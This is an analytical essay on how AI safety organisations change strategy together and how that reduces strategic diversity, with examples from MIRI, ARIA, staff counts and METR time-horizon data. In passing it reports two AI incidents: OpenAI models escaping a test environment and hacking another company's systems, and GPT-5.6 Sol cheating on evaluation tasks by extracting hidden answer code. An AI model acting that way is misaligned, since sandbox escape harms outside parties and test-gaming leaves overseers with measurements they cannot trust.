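# When AI Safety Organisations Change Strategy Together: Correlated Switching and Strategic Diversity

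## What it means for a field to change strategy together

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Its organisations read much of the same evidence, including test results for new AI models, forecasts of what the next ones will do, and each other's essays. When that evidence changes, many of them may revise their plans at about the same time and in the same direction. This helps the field if they have read the evidence correctly, but if they have misread it, most of the field is wrong at once and few people are left working on the approach that turns out to matter.

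### The field and its two kinds of work

*A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*, a guide for newcomers, calls technical alignment research and governance "the two main paths to impact". Technical safety research aims to make AI systems themselves safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reviews seven of its techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a default step in building many language models, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards those rated highly. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. Other researchers look inside a model for patterns of activity linked to concepts such as honesty, and adjust them.

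Governance is work on the laws, policies and institutions that constrain how people develop and use AI. Researchers at the institute GovAI (2026) have studied how outside reviewers could check whether AI companies keep the commitments in their own safety frameworks. Governance also includes export controls on advanced chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close a loophole that let companies use controlled chips remotely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, has a more ambitious goal. It wants governments to agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

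The two kinds of work overlap. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term "technical AI governance" for technical analysis and tools that help governments choose and enforce policies. An organisation can therefore move gradually from one kind of work towards the other, without closing one department and opening another.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, sorts about 115 organisations into researchers, funders, policy institutes, training programmes, industry, community bodies and government bodies. In the dataset, researchers and companies lean towards technical safety, while government bodies and policy institutes lean towards governance. The companies include Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable AI systems and also study their safety. The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy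 until November 2025.

People move between these roles. MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, has a stream run by Coefficient Giving's technical grantmakers. One of them was previously a research scientist at the safety organisation Apollo Research, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving* page.

### Timelines and the decision to switch

The choice between technical safety and governance depends partly on timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth most if the date is 2027. Outreach to school and college students is then worth much less, because they would still be studying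 when the critical period arrived. According to the note, many strategies do well across a range of dates. Research aimed at the short scenario also builds a community that could turn to other problems if there is more time.

MIRI reasoned roughly that short timelines favour governance, though they may not always do so. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy and communications ahead of the technical research that had been its main work. Some of its staff had found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it had predicted. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks).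 In MIRI's view, an international halt would give technical research the time it needed.

But political work can be slow too. Forethought lists support for candidates in state elections among the strategies that pay off on the later dates, since those candidates need years to reach influential office. One person within MIRI recorded a dissent from the new strategy. This person argued that MIRI's advantage was in research, and that over the next one to three years it could expect more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from new regulation.

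ARIA, a British government research agency, responded differently to similar evidence. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) is an interview with David Dalrymple, who directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. He had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI capabilities that the programme would need. Then four or five leading models in a row did better than he had expected, both in his own judgement and in measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities. Many of the capabilities he needed now looked likely to arrive anyway, so ARIA cancelled the selection of a team and put its effort into a broader toolkit for mathematically checking software, hardware and other systems. MIRI and ARIA, two years apart, both responded to faster progress than they had foreseen, but MIRI turned to policy while ARIA continued with technical work. Which way an organisation switches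 depends on its beliefs about how research, companies and governments behave, as well as on the evidence about AI.

An organisation's *switching threshold* is the strength of evidence at which it gives up one strategy for another. A small calculation with invented numbers shows where such a threshold might come from. Let *p* be the probability that an organisation assigns to short timelines. Suppose that switching gains it 3 units of impact if timelines are short, loses it 1 unit if they are long, and costs 1 unit either way in retraining and lost expertise. The expected gain from switching is then

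3*p* − (1 − *p*) − 1 = 4*p* − 2,

which is positive only when *p* is above 50%. For an organisation that could switch at no cost the expected gain would be 4*p* − 1, and its threshold would be 25%. If both organisations put the chance of short timelines at 40%, one should move and the other should stay, although they agree about everything in the forecast. Some differences in thresholds thus arise without anyone planning them, and the main proposal for protecting a field from shared mistakes is that organisations should widen those differences on purpose.

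### Shared moves and shared mistakes

*Correlated switching* means that many organisations change strategy in the same direction at about the same time, whatever the cause. The term does not imply that the change was good or bad.

*Strategic diversity* is the degree to which a field divides its effort among strategies that would fail for different reasons. Counting projects or job titles does not measure it. Dung and Mai checked their seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. One failure mode is that companies refuse to accept the "safety tax", the loss of performance or money that a safe system may require. Ten laboratories with ten different methods that impose this tax can then all fail for the same reason. A campaign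 for a law requiring every company to accept the tax could also fail, but for a different reason, such as the legislature voting it down. Dung and Mai therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to one that fails less often but under the same conditions as the others.

A strategy can go wrong through bad luck, as when a research group loses its lead scientist halfway through a project. It can also go wrong through *model error*, a mistake in the beliefs about the world on which the strategy was based. MIRI's founders, for example, set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, came to think that assumption completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such systems safe. In Yudkowsky's later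 view, carrying out the first plan skilfully would have made things worse.

A model error becomes a *common error* when many organisations share the mistaken evidence or reasoning, so that their mistakes no longer average out. *Have we already lost?* (2026), one participant's look back at "the plan" as they understood it in 2024, may describe an example. The author judges that many of the governance plans failed, in ways that reflect poorly on their own naivety at the time, and that the community largely went "all-in" on Anthropic and lost its independence. Others in the field may well dispute this, but if it is right, groups with quite different programmes had all relied in part on the same judgement about one company.

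### Ten organisations with a one-in-ten chance of error

Suppose ten organisations are each deciding whether to leave technical research for policy work, and each has a 10% chance of switching when it should have stayed. The expected number of mistaken switches is one, whether or not the errors are correlated, because expected values add either way.

The chance of a large failure, in which six or more of the ten organisations err, depends on whether their errors are independent. If they are, the probability that exactly *k* organisations err is the number of ways to choose *k* from ten, times 0.1 to the power *k*, times 0.9 to the power 10 − *k*. Adding this up for *k* from six to ten gives about 0.015%, or one chance in 6,800. If all ten instead rely on one forecast that misleads them one time in ten, they all err together or not at all, so the probability that six or more err is 10%.

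Real organisations fall somewhere in between, so the table includes a mixed case in which all ten follow a common judgement a tenth of the time and judge independently the rest of the time.

| | Independent errors | Common judgement on a tenth of occasions | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number mistaken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody is mistaken | 35% | 40% | 90% |
| Chance that six or more are mistaken | 0.015% | 1% | 10% |
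| Standard deviation of the number mistaken | 0.95 | 1.3 | 3 |

Correlation changes the spread of outcomes but not the average. Even the modest correlation in the middle column makes a majority failure almost 70 times as likely as with independent errors. Fields that move together can also benefit, since full sharing raises the chance of a perfect result from 35% to 90%.

Whether the wider spread is bad depends on how harm grows with the number of mistaken organisations. If each mistaken organisation does the same amount of harm, expected harm is equal in all three columns and correlation doesn't matter for its own sake. Often, however, later losses do more harm than early ones, because a line of research continues when the fifth-to-last group leaves it but stops when the last group does. If, for illustration, harm rises with the square of the number mistaken, expected harm is 1.9 units with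 independent errors and 10 with fully shared ones.

Dung and Mai give a similar example for safety techniques, in which ten techniques each have a 0.1 probability of failure and disaster happens only if all ten fail. The probability of disaster is one in ten billion if failures are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be safer than all ten together. Correlation makes a larger difference in their example because one working technique is enough to prevent disaster, whereas a research field probably needs more than one surviving organisation.

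### Why organisations move together

The simplest reason organisations change strategy together is that they see the same evidence. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 was visible to everyone, and 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* links the attention that followed to growing interest in regulation. METR's measurements are also public. Ten organisations may each read them carefully and reach the same conclusion in the same month without ever speaking to each other, and any flaw in the measurements would then affect all ten.

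Organisations also copy each other. A small nonprofit that sees several respected groups move into policy may reasonably infer that they know something it does not, and follow. But if those groups were themselves following someone else, an observer will mistake one judgement for several.

Concerns about reputation and money can lead organisations to the same strategy without changing anyone's mind. A director who keeps an unfashionable strategy and turns out to be wrong may look more foolish than one who was wrong along with everybody else. Funders also limit what their applicants can do. In 2026 EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, closed its Long-Term Future Fund after more than 820 grants and opened a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund focuses on technical safety and governance, and for now it will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it relates to AI. Someone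 whose biosecurity project is unrelated to AI must change it or apply elsewhere, whatever they believe about timelines.

Finally, organisations draw on a common supply of advice and recruits. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, announced that it would concentrate on AGI. It thought the same shift might be right for other organisations and individuals, and suggested that they check whether their actions matched their own best-guess timelines. Such advice reaches many people before they have chosen an employer. Training programmes and fellowships then select among them on a large scale. GovAI, for example, reported 1,300 applicants for its 2026 winter fellowship, according to *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*. If advisers or selectors change their view of which skills matter, many employers will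 see a change in who applies.

These causes can operate together, and an observer cannot tell from the switches alone which were involved. Yet they call for different responses. An organisation that has been copying others can examine the evidence for itself, but that won't help if the evidence everyone is using is wrong.

Changing strategy together is not in itself a mistake. If the evidence is good, everyone whose plans depend on it should act on it, and an organisation that holds out for the sake of variety wastes money and years of people's work. For example, if ten funders had each faced Dalrymple's decision at ARIA, and were about to pay for AI capabilities that companies were going to produce anyway, all ten should have stopped. An eleventh that carried on would have been worth its cost only as insurance against the forecast being wrong. How much of that insurance to buy depends on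 how likely the forecast is to be wrong and how hard it would be to restart the work later.

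## How far AI safety has moved together since 2023

Whether AI safety should fund a wider variety of strategies depends partly on how much variety it has lost. When MIRI announced its new strategy in January 2024, one reader replied that they were worried about an increasing push towards policy work. Counts of staff, grants and organisations suggest that governance work has grown very quickly from a small base since ChatGPT, but that technical research has grown as well. Few established organisations are known to have left one for the other.

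### Staff counts from 2022 and 2025

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) gives rounded totals of 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers, where "non-technical" covers governance, policy and work about the field itself. McAleese listed organisations and estimated each one's full-time researchers from staff pages, publications, LinkedIn and answers from employees. He added about 80 people from outside those organisations, such as independent researchers and students, whom he found among recent authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives totals of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, in full-time equivalents. On these figures, technical staffing doubled in three years and non-technical staffing grew fivefold.

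The comparison somewhat overstates the growth of governance work. In 2022 McAleese counted researchers, whereas his later non-technical list includes campaigners at Pause AI (20 staff) and officials at the European AI Office (50). His 2022 count also included 80 people outside organisations, nearly all of them technical, and his 2025 lists have no equivalent group. Of the 489 non-technical staff in his detailed table, 128 work at bodies that date from before 2023 but did not appear in the 2022 table, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Some of those people were presumably doing the same work in 2022, so part of the apparent growth comes from better coverage.

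Readers disputed many of the individual figures. In 2022 one argued that the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, is not focused on AI safety, that several other entries were too high, and that a total of about 55 non-technical researchers was more accurate. McAleese deleted two organisations and lowered some estimates, leaving 86 before rounding. In 2025 he described each figure as an intuitive guess, informed by team pages, LinkedIn and what the organisation had produced. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 staff he had assigned to it did relevant work. Another reader believed Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.

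McAleese's two snapshots are usable, though rough, but the yearly curves between them can't date a change of direction. When a reader noticed that his figures for past years had gone up between the two editions, McAleese replied that he had included more organisations and now gave each one its present size in every year since it began. GovAI therefore appears with 40 staff from 2018 onwards, although he had put it at 10 in 2022. If GovAI expanded because of ChatGPT, his graph shows the expansion four years too early.

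### The effective number of strategies

The *effective number of strategies* turns such counts into a measure of how evenly a field divides its effort. It is one divided by the sum of the squared effort shares. With two strategies it ranges from 1, when everyone follows the same one, to 2, when effort is split evenly. In 2022 three quarters of McAleese's researchers were technical, which gives

1 / (0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6.

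In 2025 the shares were 600 and 500 out of 1,100, or about 0.545 and 0.455, which gives

1 / (0.545² + 0.455²) = 1.98.

By this measure, the growth of governance work raised the field's diversity almost to its maximum. The weaknesses in the counts affect how much diversity rose, but not whether it rose.

| Count | Technical | Non-technical | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, rounded totals | 300 | 100 | 1.60 |
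| 2022, with the critic's figure of 55 | 277 | 55 | 1.38 |
| 2025, rounded totals | 600 | 500 | 1.98 |
| 2025, adding back 80 people outside organisations | 684 | 489 | 1.95 |
| 2025, without the older bodies missing in 2022 | 604 | 361 | 1.88 |
| 2025, halving the non-technical total | 600 | 250 | 1.71 |

With 600 technical staff, the non-technical figure for 2025 would have to fall to 200 before the result was back at 1.6.

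The choice of categories matters much more than these corrections. McAleese also gave each organisation a narrower label, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), evaluations or advocacy. His 23 labels give an effective number of about 7.9 for the same 2025 staff. But the largest technical label is "misc", which does not identify a strategy, and his 2022 table lacks these narrower labels, so nobody can use them to calculate a trend.

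Neither calculation shows whether the strategies would fail for different reasons, which is what strategic diversity means. MIRI and ARIA are on opposite sides of the line between technical and non-technical work, but a long stall in AI progress would undermine both of their changes of plan. As a hypothetical example, if 80% of the staff on each side had plans that work only with short timelines, grouping the field by that assumption instead of by type of work would give an effective number of 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.47.

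Safety testing is a less hypothetical example. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts about the field's strategy. Eight considered technical solutions important, and five of those eight focused on thorough safety tests for the most advanced models. Among those who emphasised regulation, the most common proposal was to require such tests before a company releases a model. A laboratory that designs the tests and an institute that writes them into law belong to different categories, but both fail if a dangerous model can pass the tests.

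### New organisations and converted ones

A field's balance can change when organisations convert from one strategy to another, or when new organisations choose differently from old ones. Only conversion takes people away from existing work. In McAleese's 2025 lists, the entries dated 2023 or later have 243 technical and 195 non-technical staff, a much weaker lean towards technical work than in the field they joined. Three government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union account for 85 of the 195 non-technical staff. The only evident conversion among the 195 is MIRI's new advocacy team, which has five people.

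Established policy groups grew too. The twelve non-technical organisations in both of McAleese's tables went from 76 staff to 166, and GovAI accounts for a third of that increase. The Center for AI Safety may have partly switched from technical work to advocacy. McAleese put it at ten technical researchers in 2022, and at five technical staff and five advocates in 2025, but these guesses are so coarse that there may have been no change. Individuals may also have moved into governance even where their employers did not. If a researcher leaves a laboratory for a policy institute and the laboratory hires a replacement, the totals show only that governance grew.

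In the 323-event dataset, governance grants grew 46-fold in five years, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. They had already reached $3.6 million by 2021, and nearly tripled to $10.3 million the year after. Technical safety still received more in 2023, at $24.6 million. Most of the proportional growth in governance grants came before ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. The size of the increase also depends on how large grants are counted. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, then the field's main donor, committed $55 million over five years to found CSET, more than all the governance grants in the dataset for 2018 and 2020 to 2023 combined. If that grant were spread evenly over its term, governance funding would have slightly more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, rather than risen twelvefold.

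The dataset lists 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, and seven in 2025. Many of the new organisations were small technical specialists in interpretability, AI security or monitoring models' written reasoning. The number of distinct AI safety papers rose from 890 in 2023 to 3,813 in 2025, which makes an exodus from research unlikely.

The author recorded only 11 changes of direction by existing organisations between 2005 and mid-2026. Three were by MIRI, in 2013, 2018 and 2024, and the 2024 change is the clear case of a move from technical research to policy. Some changes, such as 80,000 Hours' concentration on AGI in 2025, were moves from other causes towards AI, which is a different kind of correlated switching.

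The author warns that the number of events depends on how thoroughly they searched as well as on what happened. They used live sources to cover recent years in far more detail than early ones, so the count for 2024 is partly a product of better records. The figure of 11 is probably too low, because gradual changes are hard to date. An organisation that replaces departing engineers with lawyers over three years, for example, may never announce a change of strategy.

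### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI's change of strategy is the best documented, and it began well before ChatGPT. In 2013 MIRI turned to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised decision-maker would reason and act. In 2017 it made a more engineering-heavy research programme its main focus. In December 2020 Nate Soares announced on its behalf that this programme had largely failed, in that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a more promising plan and writing up its view of the problem. It had therefore left its old strategy because of evidence from its own research, and the public events of 2023 then influenced what it did next.

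Those events were at least as much political as technical. Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023 and called for a worldwide moratorium in *TIME* in March. The reactions of people outside the field pleasantly surprised MIRI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, spoke publicly about the danger. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year MIRI's new chief executive attended a forum in the US Senate, where Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Until then MIRI had placed more hope in a technical solution, despite the lack of progress on one, because it thought an international agreement would be so difficult.

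MIRI now sought a halt that would last until people understood smarter-than-human AI far better and could keep it out of careless or malicious hands. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI thought the best alternative was an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. It considered even this very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. Research remained a third objective, after policy and communications, and the announcement mentioned an expanding research team. Lisa Thiergart, the colleague who dissented, wanted that research to focus on questions regulators needed answered, such as how to write safety standards around measurable quantities. McAleese's 2025 tables show MIRI's ten-person technical programme closing in 2024 and a five-person advocacy team appearing the same year.

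In a two-way count this was a tiny gain in diversity, since a few people moved from the larger category to the smaller, but it was a heavy loss for agent foundations. The three other groups that McAleese lists under that label have eight staff between them, so MIRI had more than half of the total. The reader who worried about the push towards policy was concerned about this kind of loss. They estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the alignment problem, and that many of those shared the same basic concepts. The reader compared them to the nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades searching for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. If the shared concepts were wrong, a lack of progress would be weak evidence about whether the problem was soluble, and the field needed more people working from different starting points.

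### Disagreement among the experts

McLean's interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, while MIRI was changing course, and the experts disagreed about where the field should go. Seven emphasised regulation as a way to prevent catastrophe, but two others said they were unenthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI development in some way. Asked about the field's mistakes, three named its advocacy of a pause, and three said it had historically underestimated public outreach and policy. Interpretability was the most popular research direction, with six in favour and two against.

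These numbers don't measure how common each view was. McLean chose participants partly for the diversity of their opinions, nobody from MIRI was available, and a person who did not raise a subject may still have had a view on it. The numbers do show that senior people recommended different strategies in response to the same events in 2023. Yet four of the 17 complained that people in AI safety do not think enough for themselves. Jamie Bernardi said the field had become a major voice in AI policy while relying on the judgement of a few people. If he was right, the range of strategies may reflect fewer independent opinions than it suggests.

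### The 2026 turn towards pacing

A wider shift may have begun in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They argued that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed.

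Employees at the biggest AI companies called for a slowdown a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company's systems, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The timing fits a response to shared evidence, but the employees based their argument on the automation of research and did not mention the incident.

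Despite that headline, the signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thought this had made it possible for people with quite different beliefs to sign. MIRI's "off switch" had been a similar idea, though MIRI wanted governments to use it. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing them voluntarily before the government became involved.

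OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. OpenAI told Gold that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in a podcast that companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Anthropic was glad of the broad agreement on the need for such tools. Meta declined to comment. OpenAI and Anthropic had stated positions without attaching staff, a budget or a date to them, whereas MIRI had closed one programme and staffed another.

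Most of the signatories are also not people McAleese counted. They outnumber the 1,100 staff he counted across the whole field, and his 2025 lists include only about 110 safety and governance staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta combined. Even if he missed half of the companies' safety staff, most of the signatures would still have come from elsewhere in the industry. The letter is good evidence that opinion inside AI companies moved together, but weaker evidence that safety organisations changed what they work on.

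If they do follow, diversity could fall, reversing the change after 2022, because the field is now close to an even split and a large further move into governance would unbalance it. If half of the 600 technical staff in McAleese's count took up policy work on pacing, the split would become 300 to 800 and the effective number would fall from 1.98 to about 1.66. Some of the change might never appear in such a count. An interpretability researcher who starts building tools to verify that companies are respecting a slowdown is still doing technical work, but its value now depends on governments agreeing to one.

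## Shared evidence and shared forecasting errors

If safety organisations turn towards work on pacing, they may be relying on the same few published numbers rather than following one another. Their combined judgement is less reliable the more their errors overlap.

### Fifty organisations, five opinions

Suppose 50 organisations each estimate when companies will automate AI research, and someone averages the estimates. Independent errors partly cancel, since some organisations guess too early and others too late. If each estimate has variance σ², the average of *N* independent estimates has variance σ²/*N*. When the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average rises to

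(σ²/*N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

The *effective number of independent judgements* is the number of fully independent estimates whose average would be just as reliable. It equals

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

For 50 organisations and ρ = 0.2, this is 50/10.8, or about 4.6. At ρ = 0.5 it is 50/25.5, or about 2.

| Organisations | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
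| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 500 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent judgements can't exceed 1/ρ, however many organisations join. At ρ = 0.2, going from 50 organisations to 500 adds less than half an independent judgement, while halving the correlation among the original 50 adds almost four.

Organisations' errors can have a correlation of 0.2 even if the organisations don't think alike. If each organisation's error is the sum of a part that comes from shared sources and an independent part of its own, ρ is the fraction of the variance due to the shared part. When that fraction is a fifth, 50 opinions are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. These values of ρ are illustrations, not measurements of AI safety organisations, and the formula assumes that all the organisations are equally reliable.

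### What METR's time horizon measures

The time horizon published by METR, the testing nonprofit whose results influenced ARIA's change of plan, is probably the clearest case of a widely shared indicator. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. The "length" is the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It then runs each AI model on each task several times and fits a curve of the form

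probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time for the task and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but this does not mean it could work alone for that long or do whatever a person can do in that time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and the human testers have never seen the code before. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that someone who already knew the software might need far less time, possibly a tenth as much in some cases.

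METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Wiblin puts the doubling time since mid-2024 at four months and calls METR's chart "maybe the most-watched graph in AI".

Other sources reuse METR's data. The research group Epoch AI has a page, *METR Time Horizons*, that takes its figures directly from METR. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay by an outside forecaster, uses METR's January 2026 update to support a median forecast of three years to AGI. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which companies fully automate AI research in 2027, relies on the same concept and data, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A flaw in METR's data could therefore affect all three, and a director who consulted them might mistake them for three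 independent reasons to expect AGI soon.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks were between one and four hours long, the range of the best models' time horizons in 2025. It argues that this is far too few to support conclusions about timelines or research priorities. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of human testers is small and biased. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), still believes the core results but thinks many people overstate their precision.

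### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent values by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Until then, organisations using the published figures had all made the same overestimate, and they could not have found it by comparing their figures with each other's because they were all using the same ones.

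The mistake was small in practical terms. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals about 1.3 months of progress, and few strategies should depend on a difference that small. Other uncertainties are larger. The suite has only about 230 tasks, and METR estimates that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of just under 12 hours on the full suite but 7 hours 11 minutes on the tasks that METR has kept private. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the gap mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If 50 organisations had each decided to move into policy work once AI could complete a task that takes a person eight hours, all of them would have moved based on the full-suite figure and none based on the private-task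 figure.

A later outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, equivalent to nearly five months of progress. The direction of any remaining error is unclear. METR found that most reasonable changes to its model would lower recent horizons, whereas ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

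A steady doubling time could still mislead people who extend the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who treat each doubling as an equal step could all make the same error, even if they work independently.

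### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

By mid-2026 the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

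| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Going from 11.3 hours to 270 takes about 4.6 doublings, or roughly 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. The scoring rule therefore makes a much larger difference than the March correction did. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals. An organisation that adopted this judgement would be relying partly on OpenAI's own figures.

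### METR's results from November 2026

METR published two further sets of results in November 2026, the first after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

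Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report moved many people towards shorter timelines. It surprised METR's own staff, but Zvi had expected something similar and changed his view only slightly. Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for how long the acceleration could last, so even independent-minded readers could not check it.

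The second, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and also stressed that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), coding ability was still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An organisation that revised its strategy in the first week of November would have done so two weeks before this more mixed evidence appeared.

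### The swings in timelines, 2025–2026

Opinion about timelines reversed twice between early 2025 and mid-2026. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes the first reversal. Around the start of 2025, OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, persuaded many people that AGI was close. Sam Altman said OpenAI now knew how to build AGI, and *AI 2027* reached a very large audience.

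In the second half of the year, forecasters began to expect slower progress. Training on mathematics and code had not made models good at messier jobs such as booking a flight. *AI 2027* had also left out the growing difficulty of finding further improvements in AI, and including it delayed the forecast by one to two years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of the first general AI system moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033.

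Wiblin recorded his explanation for these longer timelines on 29 January 2026, when they were already shortening again. Over the winter, programmers had discovered that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete substantial projects on its own. In February, 80,000 Hours added a note to the written version saying that the mood had completely reversed. The organisation thought that people had probably been too calm in October 2025 and that the new urgency was probably excessive too. By July, Wiblin's own timelines were about one year shorter than in January, which he believed was fairly typical of people who followed the subject closely.

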